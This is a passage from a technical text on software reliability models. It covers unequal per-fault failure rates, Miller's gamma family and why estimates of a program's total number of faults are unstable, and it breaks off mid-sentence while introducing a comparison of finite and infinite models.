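The shape of μ(t) during a test often depends less on how many faults a program has than on how widely their failure rates vary. If some faults cause a failure every few hours and others once in a thousand years, a program with fewer than two hundred faults can keep yielding new ones for longer than any test will last.

### A separate rate for every fault

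Suppose that fault i has its own per-fault rate φᵢ, and keep the other assumptions of Jelinski and Moranda's model. The probability that fault i has caused its first failure by time t is 1 − e^(−φᵢt). Adding these probabilities over all the faults gives

μ(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−φᵢt))

and the derivative is

λ(t) = Σφᵢe^(−φᵢt)

Miller derived the other models from this construction. He called it an exponential order statistic model because its failure times are exponential waits sorted from shortest to longest, and the sorted values of a sample are called order statistics. If all the rates are equal, it reduces to the Jelinski-Moranda model.

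The factor e^(−φᵢt) is the probability that fault i is still in the program at time t. It shrinks fastest for the faults with the highest rates, so the faults that remain are increasingly those with low rates.

The formula also allows infinitely many faults if their rates have a finite sum. Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, μ(t) is at most t times that sum, so it is finite at every time t.

Miller points out that λ(t) determines the whole set of rates, so anyone who knew the curve exactly could work out every φᵢ and tell whether the number of faults was finite. But a test gives only one random series of failures, which ends when the test does.

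### 160 faults in eight bands

Consider a program with 160 faults. Twenty of them have rates between 1 and 0.1 failures an hour, twenty have rates between 0.1 and 0.01, and so on through eight tenfold bands. The rarest band runs from one failure in 10 million hours to one in 100 million. If the rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the formula for μ(t) gives:

| Execution time (hours) | Expected faults found | Found since the previous row |
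|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – |
| 10 | 25 | 18 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 105 | 20 |
| 1 million | 125 | 20 |
| 10 million | 144 | 19 |
| 100 million | 158 | 14 |
| 1 billion | 160 | 2 |

Each tenfold increase in testing time yields about 20 new faults, because it exposes roughly one more band. By hour 1,000, testers have almost certainly found any fault with a rate of 0.01 an hour, which would have caused ten failures by then if left unrepaired. They have only a 10 percent chance of having found one with a rate of 0.0001. The total number of faults found therefore grows logarithmically until testing reaches the rarest band.

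On a single machine, that would take centuries. After a year of continuous execution, testers would expect to have found 84 faults, with 76 still in the program. Those 76 would together cause only about one failure every 1,000 hours. Testers would expect to find six more faults in the second year and three or four in the third.

A million copies in continuous use would accumulate a billion hours of operation in six weeks. If users reported every failure and programmers immediately repaired each fault in every copy, they would run out of faults to repair, even though the supply had looked endless in the laboratory.

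### From a large stock to an infinite one

If the bands in the example continued forever, with 20 faults in each, the rates would still have a finite sum, because each band adds a tenth as much to the failure rate as the band above it. This infinite program would start at almost exactly the same failure intensity as the finite one. By hour 1 million, its expected number of failures would be higher by less than 0.1.

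Miller proves a general version of this result in his Theorem 4.9. The theorem concerns an infinite list of per-fault rates with a finite sum, and a program that has only the first k faults on the list. As k grows, the distribution of this program's failure times approaches that of the program with all the faults. This justifies using an infinite model as an approximation.

Leaving faults off the list lowers μ(t) by at most t times the sum of their rates. In the example, the faults beyond the eighth band have a combined rate of about one failure in 11.5 million hours, so over a million hours they add less than 0.1 to μ(t).

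The approximation holds only over a fixed period, because the finite program's μ(t) eventually levels off. A large number of faults does not guarantee a logarithmic curve. A million faults that each cause one failure in a billion hours would together cause one failure every thousand hours, and ten years of testing and repair would hardly reduce that rate. Only a wide spread of failure rates among the faults makes discoveries slow down gradually over many years.

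### Miller's gamma family

Real programs are unlikely to have exactly 20 faults in every band. Miller therefore lets the rates scatter at random around a smooth curve. In his gamma family, the density of faults at rate φ is

γφ^(α−1)e^(−βφ)

The expected number of faults in any range of rates is the area under this curve. γ scales the whole stock up or down, and faults with rates far above 1/β are scarce. α controls how the number of faults changes from one band of low rates to the next. (These are not the α and β of Duane and Crow's power law.)

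Well below 1/β, each tenfold band has 10^(−α) times as many faults as the band above it. If α is 0.1, each band has about 21 percent fewer faults than the one above, and the total is finite. If α is zero, every band has the same number, as in the extended example, and the total is infinite. If α is −0.1, each band has about 26 percent more faults than the one above.

α must stay above −1. At −1, each band would contain ten times as many faults as the one above, at a tenth of the rate. Every band would then add the same amount to the failure rate, and the sum over infinitely many bands would be infinite.

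The failure intensity follows from multiplying the density by φe^(−φt) and integrating over all rates:

λ(t) = γ∫φ^α e^(−(β+t)φ) dφ

Time enters only through β + t, and the integral is proportional to (β + t)^(−(α+1)). Writing λ₀ for the intensity at the start gives

λ(t) = λ₀(1 + t/β)^(−(α+1))

and integrating again gives, for any α except zero,

μ(t) = (λ₀β/α)[1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α)]

If α is positive, the power of (1 + t/β) approaches zero and μ(t) approaches λ₀β/α, the expected number of faults. If α is negative, both that power and μ(t) grow without limit. At α = 0, the intensity is λ₀/(1 + t/β), which is the logarithmic model with θ = 1/(λ₀β).

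The family and its limits include most of the models described so far:

- As α grows without bound while the average rate α/β stays fixed, the rates bunch together and the result is an equal-rate model, either Jelinski and Moranda's or Goel and Okumoto's.
- With α above zero, the number of faults is finite and the rates are unequal. Littlewood's Pareto model belongs here.
- With α equal to zero, the result is Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model.
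- With α between −1 and zero, the result is a generalised power law, which turns into Duane and Crow's as β approaches zero.

The table compares five members of the family. All of them start at one failure an hour, and β is set so that each gives 63 expected failures by hour 100:

| α | Expected number of faults | Failures by hour 500 | Failures by hour 1,000 | Failures by hour 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
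| Infinite (equal rates) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 172 | 128 | 147 | 169 |
| 0.1 | 838 | 148 | 189 | 319 |
| 0 | no limit | 152 | 198 | 364 |
| −0.1 | no limit | 156 | 209 | 424 |

The curve for α = 0.1 belongs to a finite-failure model, but it stays much closer to the logarithmic curve than to the equal-rate one. At hour 1,000 it is nine failures below the logarithmic curve, which is less than the standard deviation of the failure count in a single test, about 14. Finding half of the model's 838 faults would take about ten years of continuous execution, and finding 90 percent would take about 96 million years.

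### One parameter crossing zero

Within the gamma family, the sign of α determines whether the total number of failures is finite or infinite. Miller concludes that there is no sharp boundary between finite-failure and infinite-failure models for data that cover a limited period. He suggests treating the whole family as one model, named with the initials of everyone who contributed to it.

The sign of α depends on faults that testers rarely encounter. In the logarithmic model in the table, about 490 faults have rates above one failure in 100,000 hours, and infinitely many have lower rates. Together, these lower-rate faults account for less than one expected failure in the first 1,000 hours. Deleting them would turn the infinite-failure model into a finite-failure one with almost no effect on the test.

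An analyst could instead try to infer α from how quickly the failure intensity falls late in a test. When t is much larger than β, a tenfold increase in testing divides the intensity by about 12.6 if α is 0.1, by 10 if α is zero and by 7.9 if α is −0.1. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the failure rate accurately when failures are scarcest. Miller also notes that if α is close to zero, the logarithmic model may by chance fit failures generated by a finite model better than the finite model does.

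Testing before the record began changes β but not α or γ. A fault with rate φ survives τ hours of this earlier debugging with probability e^(−φτ), and multiplying the density by this factor replaces β with β + τ. An analyst who does not know τ can therefore use the same family, because the new β already includes τ.

The gamma family still excludes many possible programs. If a program combines an old, well-tested part with a new one, its μ(t) is the sum of two curves, and the sum of two gamma-family curves is not usually in the family. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller 1991) includes a paper by Miller and Ariela Sofer on what the theory requires in general. Under random, steady use and perfect repair, λ(t) must fall at a slowing pace, and its successive derivatives must alternate in sign without end. Virtually any curve with this property is possible. Sofer and Miller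 conclude that nothing justifies basing forecasts on a single parametric family, so they propose fitting the data with the closest curve that meets the general condition.

### Littlewood's Pareto model

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, rejected the assumption that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. His model has a fixed number of faults, N, whose rates follow a gamma distribution. Averaging e^(−φt) over that distribution gives the probability that testers have not yet found a given fault by time t:

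P(not found by time t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

This is a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than the exponential. If every fault has a rate of 0.01 an hour, a fault has a 0.7 percent chance of escaping 500 hours of testing, compared with 26 percent for the α = 1 values from the table.

A fault that has gone unnoticed for a long time probably has a low rate. After t hours, the average rate of the surviving faults has dropped from α/β to α/(β + t), so after i failures the program's failure rate is

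failure rate at time t = (N − i)α/(β + t)

Unlike Jelinski and Moranda's rate, this one falls between failures as well as at repairs, even when N is known. Early repairs also lower it more than late ones. With the α = 1 values, a repair at the start of the test lowers the rate by 0.0058 per hour, and one at hour 500 by 0.0015. A program with finitely many faults can therefore show diminishing returns from repair.

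The extra flexibility makes the model harder to fit. It has three unknown constants, and Barendregt and van Pul warn in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* that the maximum likelihood equations can have more than one solution.

Raftery's *Inference and prediction for a general order statistic model* (1986) shows how much differences in per-fault rates can affect a forecast, even when every model assumes a finite number of faults. It compares the equal-rate model with Littlewood's and with one in which the time to find each fault follows a Weibull distribution. Raftery restricted the Weibull model to distributions with tails at least as long as the exponential's, which Miller had shown can arise from unequal per-fault rates.

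One of Raftery's records contained 107 failures. After the first 99, the equal-rate model gave less than one chance in 10,000 of eight or more further failures, and the Weibull model gave 18 percent. Eight more occurred. At the end of the record, the equal-rate model gave a 95 percent probability that no faults remained, while the Weibull model gave 27 percent. The Weibull model also did best on a record of 136 failures, but on a third record, with only 31, no model was clearly better. Both models assume a finite number of faults, so the equal-rate model's misleadingly optimistic results in the 107-failure case came from its assumption of equal rates.

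### Measured failure rates

Nagel found the geometric series of rates in repeated debugging of the same programs. *top must read paper on software fault analysis* (The Shape of Code, 2018) describes a study in which Nagel and James Skrivan had three experienced developers independently implement one specification, then tested each program repeatedly. Miller reports that the constants of the series differ between programmers. A geometric series puts about the same number of faults in every tenfold range of rates, so Miller expects the logarithmic model to fit well in many cases. He adds that G. E. Migneault, at NASA's Langley Research Center, used geometric rates to predict successfully when new faults would appear.

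Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, found the same pattern in several older telecommunications projects at Siemens. Each fault's failure rate was typically 92 to 96 percent of the previous fault's, which puts 28 to 56 faults in each tenfold band. Their model assumes infinitely many faults because they reasoned that repairs and updates add new ones, but they had to cap the number to calculate anything. In comparisons on American military data and Siemens data, the model's forecasts were more consistent across projects than those of four established models, although on every project one of those models did better.

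Adams reported an inverse power law for IBM's very unequal failure rates, which corresponds to a negative α and so to an infinite stock of faults. But Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report that Mullen later fitted the same data better with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. That distribution works with a finite number of faults, so the power law's good fit was not evidence that the stock was infinite.

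Bishop and Bloomfield also list Mullen's estimates of the spread of fault rates in five IBM products, where the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate ranged from 2.6 to 3.5. At a value of 3, the rates of the middle two thirds of the faults span a factor of about 400. The central tenfold band of rates contains 30 percent of the faults, and the tenfold bands on either side contain 23 percent each. The number of faults found would therefore grow roughly logarithmically while testing passed through those three bands, and then the growth would tail off.

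### Finite programs with mostly uniform use

Infinite-failure models had become associated with poor repair or very uneven use. In *Infinite-failure models for a finite world*, Jones and Gregory (1994) simulated the discovery of faults in field use and in black-box testing, in which testers choose inputs without looking at the code. They found that infinite-failure models were appropriate even when repair was perfect or nearly perfect and use was uniform across the vast majority of the system. They concluded that engineers can use these models for finite software without implying that the software has unusual or undesirable characteristics.

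A simulation cannot show how many real programs behave this way, and many of the rare faults may come from the small part of the system with uneven use. But the structure of a program can make the rates unequal even when its inputs are evenly distributed. Bishop and Bloomfield model a program as a tree of decisions, with a block of code after each branch. If both branches of every decision are equally likely, a block behind five decisions runs once in 32 executions of the program, and a block behind 20 decisions runs about once in a million. Faults scattered at random through the code would then have similarly unequal rates.

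In their simulation, Bishop and Bloomfield drew each branch probability at random between zero and one. The chance of reaching a block is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the product of many random factors tends towards a log-normal distribution. The spread of this distribution grew with the number of decisions.

They then measured a program of more than 10,000 lines of C, written for the European Space Agency to calculate the parameters of an antenna array. The execution rates of its blocks were close to log-normal, and combining them with the probability that a faulty block fails when it runs gave a good prediction of the failure rates of the known faults. Changing the operational profile altered the execution rates of individual blocks by up to a factor of ten. But the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate across all blocks was 2.5 under one profile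 and 2.4 under the other, which suggests that most of the spread came from the structure of the program.

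## Why estimates of the total number of faults break down

When faults have unequal failure rates, testing can miss most of them. But the total number of faults, N, is hard to estimate even when the rates are equal and the other assumptions of Jelinski and Moranda's model hold. The maximum likelihood estimate of N is often infinite early in a test, and when it is finite, a few more failures can change it several-fold.

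### The equation for N

Suppose testers stop at the n-th failure, and the waits between failures were t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. During the i-th wait, N − i + 1 faults remain and the failure rate is φ(N − i + 1). The waits are independent and exponential, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of n exponential densities:

L(N, φ) = Πᵢ φ(N − i + 1) e^(−φ(N − i + 1)tᵢ)

For any given N, the value of φ that makes this largest is

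φ = n / Σ(N − i + 1)tᵢ

The denominator is the total exposure of the faults, with one fault-hour for each hour that each fault stays in the program, so the best φ is the number of failures per fault-hour.

Putting this φ back into L leaves a function of N alone. To find its peak, define

D = Σ(i − 1)tᵢ / Σtᵢ

Testers have found i − 1 faults during the i-th wait, so D is the number of faults found so far, averaged over the duration of the test. The slope of the logarithm of the likelihood is zero when

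Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n/(N − D)

Analysts solve this equation numerically and round the solution up or down to a whole number. Spreij points out that the waits affect the estimate of N only through D.

### When the estimate is finite

The equation does not always have a solution. Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, gave the exact condition for a finite estimate:

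D > (n − 1)/2

The condition follows from comparing the two sides of the equation when N is very large. The left side is then about n/N + n(n − 1)/(2N²), and the right side is about n/N + nD/N². The slope of the log-likelihood is the left side minus the right. If D is below (n − 1)/2, the slope is still positive at large N, so larger values of N always fit better.

If testers find faults at a steady pace, the average count over the test is about half the final count. The average is higher only if the later waits between faults are long compared with the earlier ones, so that the count spends most of the test near its final value. Littlewood and Verrall concluded that a major reason for nonsensical results was that people applied the model to programs whose reliability was getting worse.

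The estimate depends on the order of the waits as well as their lengths. Suppose five waits last, in order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours. Then D = (0×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 4×5)/15 = 2.67, which is above the threshold of 2. The estimated total is about 5.4 faults, so the model estimates that at most one fault remains. If the same waits come in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, then D is 1.8 and the estimated total is infinite.

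Reversing the order of the waits in a record changes D to (n − 1) − D, moving it to the other side of the threshold. When testers have found only a few of many faults, the failure rate has barely changed, so any order of waits is about as likely as its reverse. The estimate is then infinite about half the time, as Spreij found from the exact distribution of D. In a program with 100 equal faults, the chance of an infinite estimate is still about 40 percent after 20 failures and about 9 percent after 50.

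### Estimates from an aircraft information system

Spreij applied the model to failures from a project at the Dutch aerospace laboratory. Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen describe the system in *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*. It registered aircraft movements and had about 50,000 lines of code. They also list the failures in order, so one can calculate D. The upper limits in the table are Spreij's. If the model is right, a procedure for calculating 95 percent upper limits gives a limit at or above the true N in at least 95 percent of tests.

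| Failures found | D | Threshold | Estimate of N | 70% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 123 | infinite or very large | infinite or very large |
| 14 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 16 | 18 | 60 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 111 | infinite or very large | infinite or very large |
| 30 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 39 | 46 | 113 |
| 34 | 21.8 | 16.5 | 38 | 41 | 54 |
| 40 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 47 | 50 | 69 |

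The large swings in the estimate came from small changes in the pace of failures. The fourteenth failure followed a wait of 6.7 hours, the longest until then, and the estimate dropped to 16. The next six failures all came within five hours, and the estimate rose to 111. The record reached 43 failures, so at least 29 faults remained when the estimate of 16 implied that only two did. Many of the cases that Spreij left out of his table also had infinite upper limits.

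Analysts often calculate confidence limits for such an estimate by assuming that its error follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation only when data are plentiful, and with few failures it can make the estimate look more precise than it is. After 14 failures, Geurts and colleagues obtained a 95 percent upper limit of 22 with this method, about half the number of failures the system went on to have. Spreij's exact method gave an upper limit of 60.

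### The condition for Goel and Okumoto's model

Goel and Okumoto's model has a similar condition. When testers observe the program for a fixed period, the estimate of *a*, the expected total number of faults, is finite only if the average failure time falls in the first half of the period. Geurts and colleagues credit this result to Geert Moek in 1984. *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability* (Hossain and Dahiya, 1993) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for finite, positive and unique estimates, and proposes a modified model.

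For Jelinski and Moranda's model with a fixed period, the average must fall before a fraction (n + 1)/(2n) of the period, which is also close to one half unless n is small. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, prove this and apply the model to 16 sets of failure data that Musa had compiled. The table shows six of them:

| Data set | Failures found | Average failure time, as a share of the period | Estimate of N | Conservative 95% interval for N |
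|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 41 | 19% | 41 | 41 to 47 |
| 1 | 136 | 27% | 141 | 136 to 161 |
| 14c | 36 | 40% | 47 | 36 to infinity |
| SS4 | 196 | 45% | 435 | 264 to 26,515 |
| SS1B | 375 | 49% | 2,535 | 814 to infinity |
| SS2 | 192 | 51% | infinite | 450 to infinity |

The estimate becomes extremely sensitive to the average as the average approaches the middle of the period. Moving the average from 45 to 49 percent of the period raises the estimated number of faults from about twice the number found to nearly seven times that number. At 51 percent, the estimate is infinite.

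The estimate can also be too low. If the failures come early enough, the likelihood is highest when N equals the number of faults found, so the estimated number of remaining faults is zero. This happened in four of the 16 data sets. In one of them, with 38 failures, the conservative interval extends to 53, so the estimate is weak evidence that testing is complete.

### Many rare faults or a few common ones

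The estimates are unstable because an analyst with a short record can estimate the program's overall failure rate much better than N or φ separately. Ten faults with φ = 0.03 per hour and a thousand with φ = 0.0003 both initially cause 0.3 failures per hour. The first repair lowers the rate by 10 percent in the program with ten faults and by 0.1 percent in the program with a thousand, but random variation in the times between failures easily hides either change.

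If one draws the likelihood as a landscape over a map of N and φ, it forms a long ridge along which φ falls as N rises. The height hardly changes along much of the ridge. The table follows it for the five-wait example. The likelihoods are relative to that of a constant failure rate, and the values of φ and the failure rates are for the waits in increasing order:

| N | Best φ per hour | Failure rate at the start | Failure rate after five failures | Likelihood, order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Likelihood, order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 |
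|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.0034 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Infinite | approaches zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

In the first order, the likelihood peaks at N = 6, but at N = 100 it is still more than half as high. In the second order, the likelihood keeps rising as N goes to infinity, so the estimate is infinite, but the total gain beyond N = 20 is only 7 percent. Neither record contains much evidence about N, even though the two estimates are so different.

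The current failure rate is less uncertain than N. In the first order, it changes only from 0.29 to 0.33 an hour as N goes from 20 to infinity. A manager may therefore get a usable estimate of next week's failures from a record that barely constrains the total.

### An infinite estimate means a constant failure rate

An infinite estimate of N, as in the last row of the table, describes a program whose failure rate never changes. As N grows along the ridge, φ shrinks so that their product approaches n/T, where T is the length of the test. Each repair then removes a vanishing share of the total rate, and failures continue at n/T per hour indefinitely. The expected number of failures has no limit, as in an infinite-failure model such as Musa and Okumoto's, but it grows in a straight line instead of at a slowing rate, so the estimate is not evidence for their model. Raftery uses this constant-rate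 process as a baseline for comparing models, and notes that comparing it with a growth model tests whether debugging is improving the system at all.

The logarithmic model usually leads to the opposite result. Its failure intensity falls throughout the test, so failures come early on average and the finite model gives a finite estimate. Take the logarithmic curve with λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135, and suppose that the failures follow it exactly. Fitted by maximum likelihood, Goel and Okumoto's model then gives these totals:

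- 110 faults after 100 hours, when testers have found 63;
- 174 after 500 hours, when they have found 152;
- 213 after 1,000 hours, when they have found 198;
- 367 after 10,000 hours, when they have found 364.

Every estimate of the total is finite, although the curve has no limit. At hour 1,000, the fitted finite model predicts that only about 15 more failures will ever occur, while the logarithmic model predicts 166 more by hour 10,000. An estimate that keeps rising as testing continues is therefore a better sign that the finite model is wrong than an infinite estimate is.

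The same mistake can occur when a program has a finite number of faults with unequal failure rates. The member of Miller's gamma family with 838 faults produces about 148 failures in 500 hours. If its failures followed its average curve, Goel and Okumoto's model would estimate a total of about 167 faults. That would leave about 19 to find, but the program would still contain about 690.

### How much testing a good estimate needs

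The estimate of N does improve with testing if the assumptions hold. Geurts and colleagues derive its approximate standard error, the typical size of its error, for programs with many faults. For a program with 100 equal faults, their formula gives:

| Faults found | Faults remaining | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | about 310 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 80 | 20 | 11 |
| 90 | 10 | 5.7 |
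| 95 | 5 | 3.2 |

The formula is unreliable when testers have found very few of the faults or nearly all of them, so the first row shows only that the error is very large. The other rows show why the estimate is of limited use in deciding when to stop testing. The estimated total becomes more precise as testing continues, but managers need to know how many faults remain, and the standard error is always more than half that number. Testers can estimate the total to within a few faults only after they have found almost all of them.

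In Goel and Okumoto's model, more testing improves the estimates only up to a point, because the parameter *a* is the expected total number of faults, not the number in one program. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates don't converge to the true values even if testing goes on forever. If an endless test found 112 faults, a tester would know that the program had 112, but not whether *a* was 100 or 120. One test therefore can't give a precise estimate of *a*, though this matters little for the program being tested.

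### Checking the estimate before using it

The simplest precaution is to calculate D and not fit the model if D is below the threshold. This prevents infinite estimates, but it would not have excluded the estimate of 16 for the Dutch system. It can also bias a comparison of projects, because it removes the projects whose reliability grew least.

Forman and Singpurwalla (1977), in *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software*, proposed a stronger check. They compare the likelihood of different values of N with the bell curve expected when the data are informative. Testing stops only if the two agree and the estimate is close to the number of faults already found. The five-wait record would fail this check. In the favourable order, its estimate of 6 is close to the five faults found, but the likelihood never drops below 57 percent of its peak as N goes to infinity,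 whereas a bell curve would drop to zero. The check guards against stopping too early, but it gives the analyst no replacement estimate when the record fails, so the analyst can only continue testing.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can instead report every value of N that is compatible with the record. A common rule for an approximate 95 percent interval keeps all values whose likelihood is at least 15 percent of the maximum. For the five waits in increasing order, this gives a range from 5 to infinity, which is a fairer summary than a single estimate of 6.

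Finkelstein and colleagues build intervals that contain the true N with at least the stated probability, whatever the values of N and φ, as long as the model is correct. This guarantee makes the intervals wider, and four of the 16 have no upper limit. The lower limit can still be useful. In data set SS2, the estimate is infinite but the interval starts at 450, so the testers, who had found 192 faults, had good reason to think that most remained.

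One can reduce an unlimited interval to a single figure by taking the harmonic mean of its ends, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of infinity is zero, so the harmonic mean of 5 and infinity is 10. When the interval runs from the number of faults found to infinity, the figure is always twice the number found, however the failures were spread over the test, so it is convenient and at least not absurd but contains almost no information about the program.

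### Averaging over φ

Maximum likelihood estimation compares values of N using the likelihood at the best-fitting φ for each. Because the resulting estimate can be infinite with substantial probability, Osborne and Severini (2000), in *Inference for exponential order statistic models based on an integrated likelihood function*, average the likelihood over φ instead. In Finkelstein and colleagues' comparison, this method gave finite intervals for all 16 data sets. The intervals were 441 to 13,279 for SS2 and 38 to 122 for 14c, two data sets for which the conservative method gave no upper limit.

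When the data are weak, the choice of weights used to average over φ can determine the result. For the five waits in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, the averaged likelihood peaks at N = 6 if every value of φ has equal weight. If the weight is proportional to 1/φ, so that each tenfold range of φ counts equally, averaging reproduces the original curve and the estimate is still infinite. Both weightings are common ways to express ignorance about φ. They disagree because a large N requires a small φ, and equal weighting gives very small values little total weight.

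### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analyst assigns prior probabilities to N, which can prevent an infinite estimate. Raftery adopted this approach partly because I. B. J. Goudie and C. M. Goldie had concluded in 1981 that all the standard non-Bayesian methods of point estimation were liable to fail in the case they studied. Raftery's prior is meant to be vague and makes the probability of N proportional to 1/(N(N − 1)).

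Even a vague prior can largely determine the estimate. If an analyst knows only that the program has at least five faults, Raftery's prior gives a median of 8 faults and a 95 percent chance of no more than 80. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate when the waits come in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3. With Raftery's prior, the same waits raise the median only to 11 and the 95 percent limit to about 110, so the result looks reasonable mainly because the prior already did.

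With a longer record, the prior matters less, but the assumption about per-fault rates still matters. Raftery used two models with the same vague prior to estimate how many faults remained after a record of 136 failures. The most probable 95 percent range was 1 to 16 with equal rates and 6 to 122 with the Weibull model, which allows rates to differ. The data favoured the Weibull model by a factor of about 5,000, so an analyst who had avoided infinite estimates but still assumed equal rates would have been confidently wrong. Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian model has the same weakness because it also assumes equal rates.

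Raftery recommends reporting ranges because single estimates of N are liable to perform badly even in a Bayesian analysis. A more informative prior can be based on data from earlier projects, such as the usual number of faults per thousand lines of code. This is sensible when the projects are similar, but the early estimates then mostly reflect those earlier projects, and an unusually bad program may look normal until testers have found many of its faults.

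*Estimating the number of faults in a software program using an exponential model* (Bell Laboratories memorandum, 1987) tried maximum likelihood, a simple Bayesian estimator and the jackknife, which corrects an estimate by recalculating it with parts of the data left out. It concluded that either the right method was still unknown or estimation failure and bias were inherent in the exponential model. It favoured the second explanation but could not prove it. The flat ridge in the likelihood supports that explanation for short records, since changing the estimation method can't add information that the failure data don't contain.

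## Can failure data tell the two families apart?

An estimate of the total number of faults is useful only if the total is finite, so analysts would like to tell from the failure record whether to use a finite or an infinite model. This is possible in principle because μ(t) has a different shape in the two kinds of model. But the difference often becomes visible too late to help with the forecast, and it can have causes unrelated to the number of faults.

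### What one test can reveal

Miller proves that no single test, however long, can distinguish Jelinski and Moranda's model from Goel and Okumoto's. Suppose testers stop at time T after n failures. In both models, the n failure times are independent draws, sorted from earliest to latest, from the distribution

G(t) = (1 − e^(−φt)) / (1 − e^(−φT))

The failure times therefore help to estimate φ but not to choose between the models. The only other data is the count n, and either model can fit any count because N and a are unknown.

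Many tests could distinguish the models. Suppose that many teams each wrote and tested a program to the same specification, with φ = 0.01 per hour. If every program had exactly 100 faults, the failure counts at hour 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.8. If the number of faults followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, the standard deviation would be 8.0. A single test gives only one count, so it can't be used to estimate this spread. Miller adds that outside knowledge can help. If an analyst knew that neither N nor a could exceed 100, then 115 failures would rule out Jelinski and Moranda's model, but the probability of at least that many under Goel and Okumoto's model could still be about 8 percent.

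Both of those models are finite. One long record can distinguish a finite model from an infinite one. A comparison of Goel and Okumoto's finite curve, with 100 expected faults and φ = 0.01, and the infinite logarithmic curve, with λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135, shows how long the record must be. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the record under one curve divided by its probability under the other, measures the evidence. If failures follow the finite curve, the first 100 hours typically favour it by a factor of only about 1.1, and the logarithmic curve fits better in about two tests out of five.

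By hour 300, testers have found about 95 of the 100 faults. The failure data then typically favour the finite curve by a factor of about 13, even if the analyst refits the logarithmic curve. This is fairly good evidence, but by then only about 5 faults remain. An analyst who still chose the refitted logarithmic curve would forecast about 25 failures in the next 300 hours, when the true expected number is 5.

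### Two curves through the same points

Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, shows how far apart two forecasts from the same record can be. He plots a set of failure times up to t = 100 and draws two curves through them:

μ(t) = t/2

μ(t) = 47 ln(1 + 0.01t) / ln 2

The straight line describes a program that is not improving, and the other curve is a case of Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model. Up to t = 100, the two never differ by more than three expected failures, while the standard deviation of the count at t = 100 is about seven. Miller judged that either would probably pass a statistical test as the true model. Between t = 100 and t = 200, the straight line predicts 50 further failures and the logarithmic curve about 27. By t = 500, the predicted totals are 250 for the straight line and about 122 for the logarithmic curve.

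Miller had generated the failures from the straight line. If he had repeated the exercise many times, the logarithmic curve would have fitted better in about a quarter of the records. Observing until t = 200 would typically have favoured the straight line over that particular curve by a factor of several thousand, but that would be too late for a forecast of the period from 100 to 200.

Neither curve has a limit, so the example illustrates a general difficulty with extrapolation, which affects finite and infinite models alike. Miller concludes in *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics*, his final report on six years of work for NASA, that it is unreasonable to expect accurate predictions of reliability growth very far into the future.

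### The cost of choosing the wrong curve

Sofer and Miller measured this cost by simulation. They set up 16 Poisson processes, each with 40 expected failures by t = 100, and generated 400 records from each. To every record they fitted Goel and Okumoto's finite curve, the logarithmic curve and the power law, and then forecast the number of failures between t = 100 and t = 125. They also tried picking whichever of the three had the highest likelihood. Two of the 16 cases show what happens when the assumption is wrong:

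| True process | True expected number | Forecast, finite curve | Forecast, logarithmic curve | Forecast, power law | Forecast, best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Okumoto's, 93% of faults found | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3.62 | 5.63 | 1.91 |
| Logarithmic | 2.27 | 0.64 | 2.35 | 4.11 | 2.28 |

On average over the 400 records, an analyst who wrongly assumes a finite curve misses about 70 percent of the coming failures, and one who wrongly assumes a logarithmic curve forecasts about two and a half times too many. The first error is therefore more dangerous for someone deciding whether to release a program, while the second is more likely to waste testing time.

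Picking the best-fitting curve removes most of this bias, but individual forecasts are still less accurate than if the analyst knew the right family. In the logarithmic case, the typical error is 40 percent of the true value when the analyst picks by fit, compared with 23 percent with the logarithmic curve and 75 percent with the finite one. As Sofer and Miller point out, the comparison also favors picking by fit because the true curve was always among the three candidates, which is not guaranteed for real programs.

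### Eleven pairs of models on 16 records

Siqiao Li, Tadashi Dohi and Hiroyuki Okamura of Hiroshima University made a direct comparison of the two families on real data in *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?*. Earlier comparisons had included only a few infinite models. To get a fairer match, they took 11 distributions for the time to find a fault and built one finite and one infinite model from each. If F(t) is the probability of finding a given fault by time t, the two versions are

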